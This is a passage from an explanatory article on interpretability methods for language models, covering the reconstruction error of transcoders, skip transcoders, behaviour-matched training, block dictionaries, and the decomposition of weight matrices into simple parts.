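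The circuits also left out much of each activation. On the task prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. When the team removed latents, they kept the reconstruction error at its original value. At layer 22, this restored over half of the activation's variance, even if removing latents in earlier layers should have changed it. This test misses any effect that passes through the error, so a circuit may be more important than it appears.

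However, the error is probably not the main reason for the inconsistency. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons leave no reconstruction error, and their overlap was even lower, at 9.4%. The latent circuits were about as important and as specific to each task as the neuron circuits, but had a tenth as many units (226 instead of 2,242). A circuit of latents can therefore be a compact account of one example, but a researcher needs to check it on many others before calling it the model's method for the task.

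### Adding a dense part

If part of what an MLP does is dense, a sparse dictionary could leave that part to a separate component. A skip transcoder does this with an ordinary linear map:

$$\hat{y} = b + z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The latents then have to account only for what the linear map can't. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of skip transcoders on two models. On GPT-2, they had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders with the same number of active latents, but their replacement scores were no better. On Llama 3.2 1B, they had an overall advantage over per-layer transcoders, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders had.

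The two measures differ because the linear map acts on the whole activation, including the errors of earlier transcoders. Suppose 30% of the influence reaching the map comes from earlier error nodes. The map may reproduce its share of the MLP output perfectly, but 30% of what it passes on is still unexplained. All of the map's output counts as a success in the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from labelled nodes counts in the replacement score.

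So far, adding a dense part has shrunk the remainder without describing it. The same is true of the one-direction channel that Delisle and Tan added to autoencoders, which mainly stopped one very large component from using up the latents. A skip map for GPT-2 Small has $768^2$, or about 590,000, entries, none of them labeled. It is simpler than an arbitrary function because researchers can follow any single direction through it, but they still have to work out which directions matter.

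### Training on the model's behaviour

Braun and colleagues trained the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions. This reduced the effect of the reconstruction error on those predictions but did not help explain the error.

The five-organisation team applied the idea to attribution graphs. They further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2, with all of them in place at once, to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance barely changed (from 0.226 to 0.23), and the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

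The predictions improved while the labelled share of the computation shrank slightly, possibly because the transcoders learned to make errors that cancel out or have no effect on later layers. The team thought a different balance between the two training goals might work better, so this one attempt doesn't rule the approach out. But there is no evidence yet that the approach describes the unlabelled part of the computation, and a closer match to the model's output isn't enough to show that it does.

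### Dictionaries of planes and curves

Training a dictionary on whole planes or curves would address the problem of shape more directly. In a block dictionary, each latent is a small group of numbers with its own group of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_g D_g z_g, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert$$

If $D_g$ has two columns, one active block can represent every point on a circle exactly. The block also keeps the days of the week together, so their order is visible in $z_g$.

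A block could hold two unrelated features that often occur together rather than one circular feature. Each active block also carries two numbers instead of one, which lowers the error even if the model has no circular features. A fair comparison would have to account for the extra numbers and check that each block can't be split into separate features.

Such a method would be useful because transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report. Their graphs for addition show the kind of lookup table described earlier, where other researchers had found a helix. In 2025, they listed replacement models that preserve such structure as future work. The best evidence for the general idea comes from grouping latents after training, as Bhalla and colleagues did for temperatures and colours. But those groups describe what a dictionary has already captured in pieces,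 so they don't show that blocks would shrink the remainder, let alone describe it.

### Taking apart the weights

All of these methods approximate what passes through a network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the network's weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + u_C v_C^\top + \Delta$$

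Each part adds $u_c$ to the output in proportion to the activation's component along $v_c$, so it adds nothing when that component is zero. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. $\Delta$ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the parts, so the sum is exact by construction, as it is with error nodes. But $\Delta$ is the same for every input, whereas an attribution graph has new errors for each prompt.

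An exact sum is not informative by itself, because a matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. The parts are therefore trained so that only a few are needed on any input, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. This rules out parts that have no effect only because they cancel each other out.

Earlier versions of the method tested removing random combinations of supposedly unneeded parts, which can miss parts that do affect the output. Suppose 50 of these parts each raise some output by 0.01 and another 50 each lower it by 0.01. Removing each part with a probability of one half typically changes the output by about 0.05, but removing only the 50 that raise it lowers it by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues instead have an adversary search for the most damaging combination during training.

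They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that it balances sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders do under standard training, that its parts are about as interpretable as those of transcoders, and that it splits one feature into many less often. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which tests their account more directly than a reconstruction score does.

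The method also covers attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. Many parts in attention layers span several heads. In one case, two parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which helps the model distinguish different uses of this construction.

Decomposing the weights is the most promising of these alternatives for describing what's left, because it doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions. The parts act on the full activation, including any dense component or curve that an autoencoder would miss. But a part that responds to one direction in a complicated activation doesn't explain the rest of it. A model of 67 million parameters is also very small by current standards.

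These results also don't show that the parts account for what an autoencoder leaves out of the same model. Researchers could check this fairly easily, because the input to each part splits exactly into $v_c \cdot \hat{x}$, which comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $v_c \cdot e$, which comes from its error. If a few interpretable parts depended mainly on the error, researchers would know what the model uses the error for.
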